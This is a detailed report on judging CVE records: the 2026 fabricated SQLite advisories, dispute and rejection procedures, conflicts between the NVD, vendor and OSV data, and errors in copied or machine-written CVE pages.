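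The first four checks involve only reading, which suits an assistant with web access and a copy of the source code. Park and colleagues found that agents almost never adopted a false claim when the code they had contradicted it. In an anecdote from the SQLite case, Hipp reports that SUSE, a Linux supplier, ran many of the records through Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. He doesn't mention what material Claude had or whether it wrongly cleared any records.

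At the CVE Program's forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, held on 30 July during the SQLite affair, Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA warned that models doing this kind of triage can misjudge findings, fail without a clear warning or be manipulated. It therefore helps if the assistant reports the fact behind its conclusion. A person can confirm in a minute that json.c has 2,706 lines in version 3.41.0, but would have to redo the whole check if told only that "this record appears to be fabricated".

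The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* reports Berger's view that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking one takes as much as ever. Careless fakes like these can be easier to check than that suggests, since a line count was enough to discredit one of them. A false advisory that cited real functions in the right versions would be much harder to check, because exposing it would require reading the code closely or properly trying to reproduce the flaw.

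### What the states mean and who can change them

A CVE identifier is reserved when a CNA has set it aside but has not yet published anything about the flaw. It becomes published when the CNA releases the record, which means the CNA accepted the evidence as reasonable. The disputed tag means somebody disagrees with a published record and the disagreement is unresolved. A rejected record is one the CNA has withdrawn.

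A rejected CVE record may still describe a real flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA may reject a published record because it duplicates another one, uses the wrong identifier or has been merged with another record. In those cases, the flaw may have a different CVE number. The CNA must give its reason, so an assistant should read that before telling anyone to ignore the flaw.

Normally, only the CNA that owns a record can edit, tag or reject it. In urgent cases, one of the program's top-level bodies can ask the secretariat to correct it. ManKier's *cve-reject*, a manual page for a tool that CNAs use, notes that rejecting a published record removes the CNA's data and any that ADPs have added. The CNA can later republish a rejected record, according to the CVE Program's guide to its record editor.

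According to the same guide, the editor adds a severity section to every new record with each setting at its maximum, which gives a score of 10.0 until the CNA changes or deletes it. A score of 10.0 may therefore be a default that someone forgot to change.

Members of the CVE Program must show the disputed tag and its explanation wherever they display a record, but developers of AI assistants do not have to. If a developer passes only the description, score and version numbers to the model, the model does not receive the tag, although the guide also tells CNAs to mention the dispute in the description.

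### How a dispute runs

Anyone may dispute a record. Under the dispute policy of 2022, the objector sends the CNA a written case with evidence. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge it and five more to decide. It may take longer if it tells the parties, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, the objector can take the case to the CNA's supervising body, called its Root, then to a top-level Root, and finally to the Council of Roots, which need not accept it. If the objection is valid but the CNA refuses to change the record, a CNA of last resort adds the disputed tag. A second version of the policy took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

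MITRE is the program's secretariat, a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort, so someone who objects to a record it published would first ask MITRE to reconsider and then appeal to another part of MITRE.

Disputes can take much longer than the policy suggests. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes how a reporter wanted a CVE for a bug that curl's developers considered too unlikely to matter. By then curl had become a CNA and could make the first decision on such questions itself. The dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, received much the same answer each time, and ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, after 134 days.

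The SQLite records disappeared within days. Hipp credits pushback from several outside organisations and says MITRE ignores SQLite's own developers. A smaller project with no security company investigating its case might wait far longer.

Many disputes over CVE records remain unresolved. runZero found 120 records with 2025 numbers that were still disputed in January 2026, and only 18 that their CNAs had rejected after a dispute. For 2024 the figures were 105 and 82. If these two groups make up all the disputed records, about 13% of disputes over 2025 records and 44% of those over 2024 records had led to rejection. The rate varies too much for an assistant to treat the "disputed" tag as a sign that a record is probably false.

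CNAs also differ on when to mark a record as disputed and when to reject it. VulDB tags a record as disputed if the objection is reasonable and rejects it if the entry is entirely wrong. In November 2025 Art Manion, a member of the CVE Board, asked VulDB to mark three records about the network program dnsmasq as disputed, but VulDB rejected them instead. In the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision on permanently disputed records, while others saw more value in showing readers both views. Until the program settles this, an assistant does best to give both views and name who holds each.

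### A real bug with a contested record

The SQLite records failed because their claims did not match the code. CVE-2020-19909, an older record about curl, would have passed every check in the table except the one against the maintainer's page.

In July 2019 someone reported to curl's security team that a very large value for the tool's retry delay could cause an integer overflow, in which a number grows too big for the space the program gives it. The developers decided it was an ordinary bug, fixed it two days later and released the fix that September. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, Stenberg (2023) explains that curl's developers learned from an outsider's email in August 2023 that somebody had obtained a CVE for the bug, but they could not find out who.

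Curl asked MITRE to reject the record. Curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) reproduces MITRE's reply that the overflow is a valid weakness and could lead to denial of service, because curl might retry requests far more often than the user had asked. MITRE kept the record and marked it as disputed. The CVE program's current rules also lean toward keeping records, since CNAs should accept a supplier's judgement that a vulnerability exists but have no matching rule for a supplier's judgement that one does not.

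Curl then asked the NVD to lower its severity score. Stenberg (2023) reports in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* that the NVD's staff offered to reconsider three of the inputs to the score and linked to Reddit discussions in support. As far as he knew, no curl developer had taken part in those discussions. The NVD eventually reduced the score to 3.3, which is rated low.

The maintainers and MITRE agreed on what the code did but disagreed about whether anyone could gain from exploiting the bug, so an assistant could not have resolved the dispute by reading more of the source. For a record like this, the assistant can report that the bug was real, that version 7.66.0 fixed it, and that the maintainers and MITRE disagree about its importance. Most teams need only the version number to decide what to do.

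### Why false records get through

False CVE records can get published mainly because the process relies on trust. According to Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, MITRE and most other CNAs that handle other people's software trust requesters to have verified their claims, because they often lack the money, software or technical details to check for themselves. Berger adds that MITRE does no real identity check on people who use its public form, and that nobody in the process has to reproduce the flaw. In the SQLite case, the public references were the requester's own GitHub pages.

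A CNA that is considering a report about someone else's product should normally try to notify the supplier. CNAs of last resort may skip this step to save effort, and Hipp confirms that nobody from MITRE contacted SQLite's developers, who could have refuted these claims quickly. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that CNAs of last resort depend on suppliers for product expertise, but that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check findings in time.

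A project can gain more control by becoming a CNA, as curl did. Stenberg calls the role low-maintenance and has used it to publish 57 vulnerabilities. When a forum participant suggested that Hipp do the same, he looked at the instructions and replied that it was "a lot of process". MITRE plans changes for the second half of 2026, including a way to verify that a request comes from the supplier, a form that collects better evidence, and technology to help assess claims.

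Berger also blames the decline of analysis at the NVD, whose experts he describes as a safety net that broke in February 2024. NIST fell behind in 2025 even though it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

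Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically enriched only exploited flaws and flaws in federal or critical software, and has labelled the rest as lowest priority. It uses the definition of "critical" in Executive Order 14028 (The Hacker News, *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment*, 2026). NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into an unscheduled category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will consider the request as resources allow.

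NIST has also stopped routinely re-analysing records that change after enrichment. It now re-analyses a record only when it knows that a change materially affects its data, so the score and product list on an NVD page may reflect an earlier version of the record.

The lowest-priority label reflects how much damage a flaw could do across many systems, and an assistant should not present it as doubt about whether the flaw exists. More enrichment might not have stopped the SQLite records. Berger says the NVD processed them, perhaps because so much government software contains SQLite, and marked them as critical. In the curl case, which predates the slowdown, NVD staff told Stenberg that they would not remove a record that MITRE considered genuine. Their analysis mostly added scores and product names to claims that others had already accepted.

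### Is the growth in records a crisis?

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the 30 July forum, and most who described their experience there reported a sharp rise in work. Some had seen a tenfold increase in reports. The CVE Program's summary lists duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings among the most common complaints, and identifies sorting real flaws from noise as the biggest burden. Stig Palmquist, who works with the maintainers of Perl packages, said that machine-written reports can be so long that even the legitimate ones are harder to assess.

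Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a vulnerability data analysis company, argued in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" that a longer CVE list doesn't mean the situation is out of control, because the CVE Program exists to name flaws. More organisations now find and report vulnerabilities, including some that might once have gone undocumented, and only a small share need urgent action. In his view, talk of an apocalypse pushes managers and vendors into unproductive responses, and people should judge progress by how many flaws attackers exploit and how many get fixed. His colleague Ben Edwards saw signs of recent growth in CNAs' publication figures, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes about AI.

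These positions are largely compatible. The complaints came mostly from people who read reports before publication, while Gamblin was talking about the published list and the risk it represents. Even if all 54 fabrications in the SQLite batch had become CVE records, they would have made up only about one in 1,900 of the records published by mid-November.

Many teams use severity scores to decide what to look at first, so the argument that few records matter is less reassuring when false records have critical scores. Nobody knows how many false records remain on the list, because counts of rejected identifiers can't include false records that nobody has noticed. By runZero's count, CNAs withdrew 1,545 of the 1,648 rejected identifiers from 2025 before publishing anything, typically as internal housekeeping.

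One proposal at the forum would apply some of JFrog's checks much earlier. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, is helping to develop MINT, a system that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the report's quality and severity in the context of the project, and writes a summary for the maintainer to confirm. Such a tool could have caught several of the SQLite advisories before they became CVE records.

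### Real flaws in machine-written reports

It would be dangerous to build an assistant that assumes every new CVE against SQLite is fake. Hipp advised his readers that they could "probably assume" this, which was reasonable in the week he wrote it, but another participant in the thread pointed out that a few CVEs against SQLite had been valid.

A team that rejects findings because AI helped to produce them can miss real vulnerabilities, as curl's experience in 2026 shows. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, described a "tsunami of high quality vulnerability reports", averaging more than one a day, and had 13 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced. A week later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, put the number at 18. He also described a list of 22 issues from an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, who had spent a week on curl's code and presumably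 used OpenAI's models. Curl's developers had by then confirmed one of the 22 as a vulnerability.

Writing style is a poor guide to whether a reported flaw is real, because honest people also use AI to write reports. Forum participants said AI helped them draft CVE descriptions, write advisories and translate messages, and some had noticed better language and proof-of-concept code in recent reports. A fluent, formulaic advisory could come from a careful researcher whose first language isn't English or from someone who never looked at the source code.

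JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and GPTZero classified them all as AI-generated. Berger gives no results for genuine advisories, so it is unclear how often GPTZero would flag those too. Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine wrote an advisory, and a machine-written advisory can describe a real flaw. The missing function and the impossible line numbers would have been enough to discredit the SQLite entries even if a person had written them. A team might use a detector to decide which reports to check first, but the result should not count towards the verdict on whether a flaw is real.

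A team that judges reports by their source can miss a real bug. One of the 55 advisories in this batch described a real bug, and MITRE seems to have rejected every record in the batch, possibly including one for that bug. Users of the affected software would still need the fix.

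## Reconciling records that disagree about one vulnerability

Even when a team is sure that a flaw is real, sources may disagree about whether its own systems are vulnerable. The NVD may list the installed version as affected while the supplier lists it as fixed. Both may have been careful but described different packages of the same code, made different assumptions about how people use it, or used information from different dates. An assistant that always trusts one database, or always goes with the majority, will get some of these cases wrong.

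### Affected and fixed versions

Maintainers normally know where a range of affected versions ends, because they wrote and released the fix. To find where it begins, somebody has to search the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, and often nobody does.

In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced by hand the commit that introduced each of 557 recent flaws in 205 open-source C or C++ projects. They then checked the NVD's affected-version ranges for the roughly 400 flaws that their automated tool had also traced correctly. The NVD's range began too early in 85% of these cases, and the largest error was 9,765 days, or almost 27 years. The researchers suggest that the NVD's analysts often know only the fixed version and so mark every earlier version as vulnerable.

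The researchers reported 16 of these errors, in projects such as the Linux kernel and ImageMagick, and the NVD corrected all 16. They did not report the rest because the NVD wants a public write-up for each one, with a proof of concept or a detailed analysis of the code.

A version range that begins too early causes false alarms on very old versions. The study did not measure errors in where ranges end, which are more dangerous because they can make a vulnerable version look fixed.

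Two tools can also interpret the same version range differently. Version 1.4.0-alpha.1 is a pre-release of 1.4.0, so it technically falls within "before 1.4.0". Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) write in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* that some tools count pre-releases as affected, while others ignore them unless the advisory names them.

Some records disagree only because they were updated at different times. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem*, point out that suppliers may publish details before the public databases include them, and that each database updates on its own schedule. An assistant that records when each source last changed can often tell that one range of affected versions is a correction of the other.

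### Product names and packages

The NVD identifies software by supplier and product, using a naming scheme called CPE. GHSA and OSV identify packages within a particular collection, such as PyPI for Python or Maven for Java. Mandl and Mandl give the example of Log4j, the Java logging library. The same copy may appear as `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar` on disk, as `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core:2.14.1` in Maven, and under a CPE name beginning `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1` in the NVD. No complete table translates between these schemes, so a tool can attach a flaw to the wrong component or miss it.

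At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended recording a package URL for each component in a product's inventory. A package URL is a standard identifier that includes the collection, name and version, so an assistant can search more precisely with it than with a product name.

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a system is safe. GitHub links only the advisories it has reviewed to packages and versions, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted 35,774 reviewed advisories in September. The CVE list is about ten times as long. The NVD has gaps too. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found 47 CVEs with no NVD entry, including a critical flaw in dompdf, a program that converts web pages to PDF. Because 99.3% of GitHub's advisories in that study referred to the NVD, a flaw missing from one database may well be missing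 from the other.

The same code can also reach a machine in more than one package. An image library might come with the operating system, while a Python package bundles its own copy. The advisories for the two packages can list different fixed versions and both be correct. Updating one package leaves the other copy vulnerable.

### Backported fixes and failed exploits

Many operating system suppliers avoid adding new features in the middle of a release. When a flaw appears in a package, they backport the security fix, which means adding only that fix to the older version they already ship. The main version number stays the same, so a tool that compares only version numbers will still report the package as vulnerable.

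In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) ran into this problem while testing a system that uses language models to build a test environment and write an exploit for a given CVE. The system reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs. One of them was CVE-2023-22809, a flaw in sudo, the program that lets Linux users run commands with another user's rights. The flaw lets a local user edit files that should be off limits. It affects versions 1.8.0 to 1.9.12p1 as the sudo project released them. The Linux distribution Debian 11 supplied version 1.9.5p2.

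The exploit was correct but failed because Debian had already added the fix to its package. The researchers had to compile version 1.9.12p1 from the sudo project's own source to get a vulnerable target.

Another failure is harder to explain. CVE-2023-25667 is an integer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. According to the CVE description, it occurs when the number of frames in a recording, multiplied by the height, width and number of colour channels, is at least 2³¹ and less than 2³². Its example is a full-HD recording of at least 346 frames. An exploit with 346 frames did not trigger the flaw, but the exploit linked from the record, which used 519 frames, did. Lotfi and colleagues took this as a sign that the description was inaccurate.

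The arithmetic in the description is right, though. A full-HD frame with three colour channels contains 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, and 346 is the smallest number of such frames that reaches 2³¹. Both 346 and 519 frames fall within the stated range. The test file may have been faulty, since the system sometimes generated files with the wrong frame count, or the flaw may depend on something the description leaves out. A team testing for the flaw would do better with 519 frames, but one blocking dangerous files should still use the lower limit.

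Even a correct match on product and version may not mean that a system is vulnerable. CVE-2024-6874 affects curl's library only in builds that use Apple's component for international domain names. A Linux server can therefore run a listed version without being vulnerable.

### Severity

CVSS 3.1 computes its score from eight inputs. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares these inputs for 44,180 CVEs that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the median record differed from the NVD's version in at least one input. The final scores differed in 26,931 (about 61%) of a smaller set of 43,997 records.

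Disagreement appears to have fallen since then. In records from February 2025 to March 2026, 16% of CNAs had a median difference of at least one input, down from 48% earlier by the same method. That method counts a record as an agreement if only the CNA scored it, so the figure can also fall because the NVD scored fewer records. Now that NIST has stopped routinely adding a second score, many disagreements will not show up in the records.

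The researchers asked the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts why scores differ. Some differences were justified. A Linux supplier that switches on extra protections by default can reasonably give a flaw a lower score in its own package than the original project would. Suppliers also have internal information that the NVD's analysts lack, and those analysts may assume the worst when a description leaves out a detail. A single CVE can also cover several attacks, such as a damaging one that is hard to carry out and a less damaging one that is easy. Some scorers rate the most damaging attack, while others combine features of all of them.

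Four organisations disagreed about CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in the container program runC. The NVD and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, rated the attack as simple, while Red Hat and SUSE rated it as complex. Within each pair, both organisations had used the same description, so the wording probably influenced the ratings. Two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed that it was simple but found it required administrator rights inside the container, which none of the four organisations had assumed.

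Under the CVSS formula, these inputs give 8.6 for the NVD and Canonical, 7.7 for Red Hat and 7.5 for SUSE. The analysts' inputs also give 7.7, so their score would have matched Red Hat's even though they disagreed with Red Hat about how difficult the attack is and what privileges it needs. An assistant has to compare the inputs to notice the disagreement.

Asking a model to rescore the flaw from its description is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. In 75 of 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with the same description, type of weakness and product, the CVEs still had different sets of scoring inputs. The researchers also rebuilt an earlier model that predicts these inputs from descriptions. On records from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, its accuracy in predicting whether an attack needs a victim to act, such as by clicking a link, was about 40% lower than its developers had originally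 reported.

### Exploitation status

Sources also use "exploited" to mean different things. It may mean that exploit code is public, that a company has seen attempted attacks, or that attackers have broken into real systems. A score such as EPSS is a forecast, not a record of attacks.

In September, CISA (2026) announced that it would end its weekly bulletin of vulnerabilities sorted by severity, and referred readers to its KEV catalogue and suppliers' own advisories. A KEV entry is strong evidence that a vulnerability has been exploited, but a missing entry is weak evidence of safety, because there may be attacks that nobody has noticed yet. If a supplier reports attacks on a vulnerability that KEV doesn't list, the two sources don't contradict each other, and the assistant should pass on the supplier's report with its date.

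### Differences between whole scans

These differences add up when a tool checks an entire system. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven vulnerability scanners on the same 48 container images, packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run. Each scanner's total across the images ranged from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities.

The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of findings the two shared by the total number of different findings they made. Trivy and Grype overlapped most, at 69%, and no other pair exceeded 38%. The scanners' choice of databases was the strongest influence the researchers found. The similarity of two scanners' databases correlated at 0.88 with the overlap in their findings.

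This is only indirect evidence about the databases, because scanners also differ in how they recognise components. No recent study seems to have directly counted how often the NVD, GHSA and OSV contradict one another about the same CVE.

### A worked example

Suppose a team asks whether the sudo flaw CVE-2023-22809 affects its Debian 11 server, which has package version `1.9.5p2-3+deb11u1` installed. The part before the hyphen is the sudo project's version number, and the rest is Debian's own revision. The ending `deb11u1` marks Debian's first update to this package for Debian 11. An assistant that looked at only one source would answer as follows.

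| Source | Software it covers | Fixed version | Answer from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | The sudo project's own releases | 1.9.12p2 | Affected, since 1.9.5p2 is in the range |
| Debian's advisory, DSA-5321-1 | Debian 11's sudo package | 1.9.5p2-3+deb11u1 | Not affected |
| GHSA, unreviewed entry | No package listed | None listed | Affected, if the assistant relies on the copied description |
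| OSV, Debian entry | Debian 11's sudo package | 1.9.5p2-3+deb11u1 | Not affected |
| After reconciliation | The installed package | 1.9.5p2-3+deb11u1 | Not affected |

The sources are evenly split, but they make only two independent claims, because GHSA copied its description from the CVE record and OSV took its entry from Debian. The two claims are compatible because they concern different packages. A good answer would be: "Your sudo package is not affected, because Debian fixed this flaw in the revision you have installed. The NVD lists 1.9.5p2 as vulnerable because its range covers the sudo project's own releases."

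Debian shipped revision `1.9.5p2-3` before the fix, so a server that still has it is vulnerable, even though Lotfi and colleagues describe Debian's 1.9.5p2 as safe. A server running 1.9.5p2 compiled from the sudo project's source is also vulnerable, and Debian's advisory does not apply to it.

Many inventories would record all three servers as "sudo 1.9.5p2". With only that information, an assistant can't tell whether a particular server is vulnerable, so it should ask for the full package version and where the package came from.

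### Choosing a source for each field

The sudo example works because Debian knows which fixes it has put in its own package. Debian isn't necessarily the best source on whether attackers are using the flaw, so an assistant needs to choose a source for each field of a record separately.

| Question | Source to prefer | When to look further |
|---|---|---|
| Is the installed version affected? | Whoever ships the installed package | The supplier has not assessed the flaw or no longer supports the version |
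| Which package contains the flaw? | The supplier's advisory, or a reviewed GHSA or OSV entry for a programming-language package | Another package may bundle the same code |
| How severe is it? | The score whose assumptions fit the team's own system | The available scores lead to different deadlines |
| Are attackers using it? | KEV and the supplier's advisory | Neither reports any attacks |
| What triggers it? | The maintainers' advisory and the code | The description and a working exploit disagree |

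The assistant should report any disagreement in its answer, name each source, and explain the difference if it knows the reason. A team that sees only "not affected" may later find the NVD entry and assume the assistant missed it. The explanation also lets someone check the decisive fact, which in the sudo case is a single package version.

A disagreement between records matters when it could change what a team does. The scores for runC range from 7.5 to 8.6, all of which count as high under CVSS. A team with one deadline for all high-severity flaws can simply report the difference. If a team patches urgently only above 8.0, the deadline depends on which score it uses, so the assistant should leave that choice to a person.

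An assistant that abstains in this way should identify the missing fact and how to get it, but it shouldn't delay the patch. If updating a server takes little effort, the team can install the update even when the assistant can't tell whether the server is vulnerable.

### Whether suppliers understate severity

One risk of relying on suppliers is that they have a reason to give flaws in their own products low scores, because they may lose customers if a flaw looks serious.

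Zhang and colleagues tested which types of CNA score higher or lower than the NVD, using the 26,931 records in which the scores differed. In their statistical model, vendors score about 0.3 points below the NVD, before a small adjustment for the length of the description. The model's baseline is almost 1.5 points below the NVD, and being a vendor adds about 1.2. They concluded that vendors tend to score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, which would contradict the objection, but 1.2 is the difference from the baseline.

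By the same calculation, research organisations' scores are between 1.8 and 2.6 points lower than the NVD's, depending on who scored first. Many of these organisations assess other companies' products and have no sales to protect, so a low score isn't good evidence of self-interest. The NVD's scores aren't a neutral standard, since its analysts may assume the worst when they lack details. But the model explains only about 12% of the variation, and the average gap could easily be 0.3 even if a few companies badly understated their flaws.

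The objection is therefore a stronger reason to be careful with suppliers' severity scores than to distrust their reports about fixes. Anyone can check whether Debian's sudo package contains the fix, because Debian publishes the source code and a list of changes. For a closed-source product, a team may have to take the supplier's word or run its own tests.

A team can limit the damage from a low score by not delaying a patch because of that score alone. If a supplier rates a flaw as moderate but CISA lists it as exploited, the team should set its deadline by the evidence of attacks. If nobody has reported attacks, the assistant can compare the supplier's scoring inputs with the NVD's and ask the supplier to explain the one that lowers the score. The team can check an explanation such as "this feature is off by default" on its own servers.

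## Community edits, copied advisories and machine-written CVE pages

Details about vulnerabilities often change as they pass between sites, though Debian's fixed version number for sudo reached OSV unchanged. Outsiders can edit some of the databases that scanners and assistants rely on, and many websites rewrite what they copy. An assistant that retrieves several such pages has to work out which ones are based on a first-hand examination of the software.

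### Who can edit an advisory

Anyone can propose a change to a GHSA advisory through a public pull request. Curators from GitHub's Security Lab review each proposal, which can change any detail, including the severity, except the EPSS score, which GitHub takes directly from FIRST. If the advisory began in a repository on GitHub, GitHub also tags the original publisher, who may comment. An advisory copied from the NVD has no such publisher for the curators to consult.

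If the curators accept the change, GitHub publishes it and credits the proposer as an "Analyst". The advisories are files in a public Git repository, so anyone can see what changed and when.

GitHub's guide gives no deadline for reviews, but an accepted change can spread quickly. OSV imports GHSA and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, aims to keep its data no more than 15 minutes behind its sources 99.5% of the time. Scanners that query OSV could therefore receive an incorrect fixed-version number within minutes of its approval.

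OSV asks people to report an error in a record to the database that supplied it, and to contact OSV only if that fails. Pollock and de Nysschen (2024) wrote in *OSV's approach to data quality* that OSV was importing records from almost 30 such databases. Each has its own procedure for corrections, and some are Git repositories that may accept pull requests. To find out who is responsible for an OSV record, an assistant has to follow the link to the record's source.

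### Is open editing a risk?

Malicious edits to GHSA are possible, but GitHub's documentation and the published accounts of the SQLite affair describe none. The most damaging edit would probably be a small one that lowered the version listed as fixed, because scanners would stop warning people whose systems were still vulnerable. A curator would have to compare the change with the project's code to catch it.

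Curators have also become busier. *Agents on the Patch Path* found that GHSA had 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 by 23 September, compared with no more than 3,693 from any of the previous three years.

Official bodies add errors too. In the forum thread that Hipp started about the SQLite records, one participant wrote that MITRE had for years added links to CVE records, and that the original reporters had apparently not supplied these links. Some were dead and others led to unrelated websites. The participant said MITRE cleaned up the links they pointed out but did not look for the rest. This is one person's complaint, but in this case only an outsider seems to have been looking for the errors.

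When GitHub introduced open editing in 2022, it argued that researchers, academics and enthusiasts could add information and context. Such contributors often know more than the curators. The researchers who found that most of the NVD ranges they checked began too early reported 16 errors, and all were corrected. In the SQLite case, Red Hat's *Bug 2507909* (2026) was a ticket for the maintainers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, to deal with CVE-2026-51296. The maintainers closed it as "not a bug" in under five hours on 28 July, three days before MITRE rejected the record.

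There is therefore better evidence for the benefits of open editing than for the feared harm. A team can keep most of the benefit and limit the risk by treating an advisory's fixed version as unverified if it was recently lowered. The assistant can look up the change in GHSA's history, read the reason given and check the code before it tells anyone that a system is safe.

### Pages written by templates and models

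Many sites publish a page for each CVE. They take the description from the CVE record and often use a template or a language model to write the rest. The SQLite records are useful for studying these additions because the flaws did not exist, so the added details could not have come from new findings.

Akaoma's *CVE-2026-51303 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) claims in its description that an attacker could crash SQLite, read its memory or run code, but further down it rates the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "None". The score was still missing when the site made the page, so the template probably turned empty fields into "None". When a page like this covers a real flaw, an assistant that retrieves only the lower part could report a dangerous vulnerability as harmless.

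OffSeq's *CVE-2026-51293* has a machine-written analysis dated 18 minutes after the site added the record. The workaround it gives is to "avoid invoking the vulnerable function sequence if possible". SQLite calls the named functions internally, so users would have no direct way to follow this advice even if the flaw were real.

Wiz, a cloud security company, labels its CVE pages as AI-generated. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* (2026) opens by describing a vulnerability in SQLite 3.41 and says that version 3.41.1 fixed it on 2 May 2026, though SQLite's developers released that version in March 2023. The page then correctly reports that MITRE rejected the record, but an assistant that quoted only the first two sentences would omit the rejection.

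In Wiz's *CVE-2026-51293*, the model wrote that the SQLite project had made no public statement "acknowledging the vulnerability" and that it had found no notable comment from independent researchers. The statement about SQLite was true, but a reader would take it to mean that the developers had been silent. Hipp had publicly called the whole batch fake on 29 July, and JFrog published its analysis the next day.

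### Small changes in retelling

Articles about the affair also changed details, though their main point was right. Coopersmith had limited his remark about trusting requesters to CNAs that handle other people's software. Hyrax's *Fake SQLite CVEs Rated 9.8 Critical Made It Into NVD* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells code review, quotes his sentence without that limit. A reader of only that version would wrongly apply the criticism to CNAs such as curl, whose developers assess flaws in their own code.

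Accounts of the advisories also changed the numbers. The 55 advisories covered three products, but Noqta's *AI Slop CVEs* (2026) refers to "54 of 55 SQLite CVEs". It also dates JFrog's article 3 August instead of 30 July, which places it after the rejection. The Czech headline of AbcLinuxu's *55 kritických bezpečnostních chyb v SQLite je jenom AI slop* describes all 55 as critical flaws in SQLite, but only three of the six entries that Berger examined in detail had critical scores, and one of the 55 advisories described a real bug. The Next Web reported that the missing function arrived a year after the version it supposedly broke, but the gap was more than two years.

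The headline of Love (2022), *Researchers discover over 47,300 GitHub repositories offering fake PoC exploits*, gives a figure nearly ten times too high. According to the article's own text, researchers in Leiden examined 47,313 repositories and classified 4,893 of them, about 10%, as malicious. Search tools often return a title and a short extract, so an assistant could easily repeat the headline's figure.

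Articles that repeat each other may contain no obvious errors. The website 3L3C published *Fake PoCs and AI Slop* and *Stop AI Slop PoCs From Wrecking Vulnerability Response*, both about broken exploits for React2Shell, a critical flaw in web software. They make the same argument in the same order and give much the same advice in different words. One has a section headed "What to do next (especially if you're trying to generate leads)", which looks like a leftover from instructions to a model. The advice is mostly sensible, but an assistant that found both articles would still have only one opinion to draw on.

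### Copies that outlived the rejection

MITRE rejected CVE-2026-51297 on the afternoon of 31 July, and the NVD marked it as rejected within the hour. These times come from CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), where Luxembourg's incident response centre shows several organisations' data about the CVE. Some other copies of the SQLite records were still out of date days, weeks or months later.

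The pages include entries in two security companies' vulnerability databases: Invicti's *Sqlite Use After Free Vulnerability (CVE-2026-51302)* and Averlon's *CVE-2026-51300* and *CVE-2026-51303*. Others are on public services: OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) and Red Hat's bug tracker ticket *Bug 2507543 (CVE-2026-51302)* (2026). Any of them may have changed since the date in the table.

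| Copy | Record | Date of checking (2026) | What the copy showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invicti | CVE-2026-51302 | 6 August | Original description, no rejection |
| OSV | CVE-2026-51302 | 21 August | Valid, 7.5 (high) |
| Averlon | CVE-2026-51303 | 25 August | Valid, 9.8 (critical) |
| Averlon | CVE-2026-51300 | 26 August | Valid, 9.1 (critical) |
| Red Hat's bug tracker | CVE-2026-51302 | 29 August | Open ticket with the original description |
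| SUSE's data, shown by CIRCL | CVE-2026-51297 | 23 September | "Important", in a file last updated on 1 August |
| OpenCVE | CVE-2026-51302 | 14 November | Rejected, but headed "10.0 Critical" |

OSV's copy matters most for scanners. OSV omits withdrawn records from the results of package queries and clearly marks them as withdrawn in lookups by identifier. But the machine-readable copy OSV served on 22 August had no withdrawal mark, so a scanner could still have reported the flaw in SQLite 3.41.0.

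That copy also had a modification date of 1 August, the day after the rejection. OSV updates this date whenever it changes a record's list of aliases, the identifiers other databases use for the same flaw. The date is therefore not evidence that somebody reviewed the record after the rejection and left it standing, though an assistant might conclude that.

The 10.0 score on OpenCVE's page was out of date. It matches Red Hat's first score for the flaw, but Red Hat later lowered its score to 7.6, and MITRE then rejected the record.

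Even a corrected page can mislead an assistant that retrieves only part of it. In *CVE-2026-51296*, Red Hat calls the CVE fictitious and notes its rejection, but the description above that statement still begins "A flaw was found in SQLite". Retrieval systems often split pages into passages, so an assistant might receive the description without the correction.

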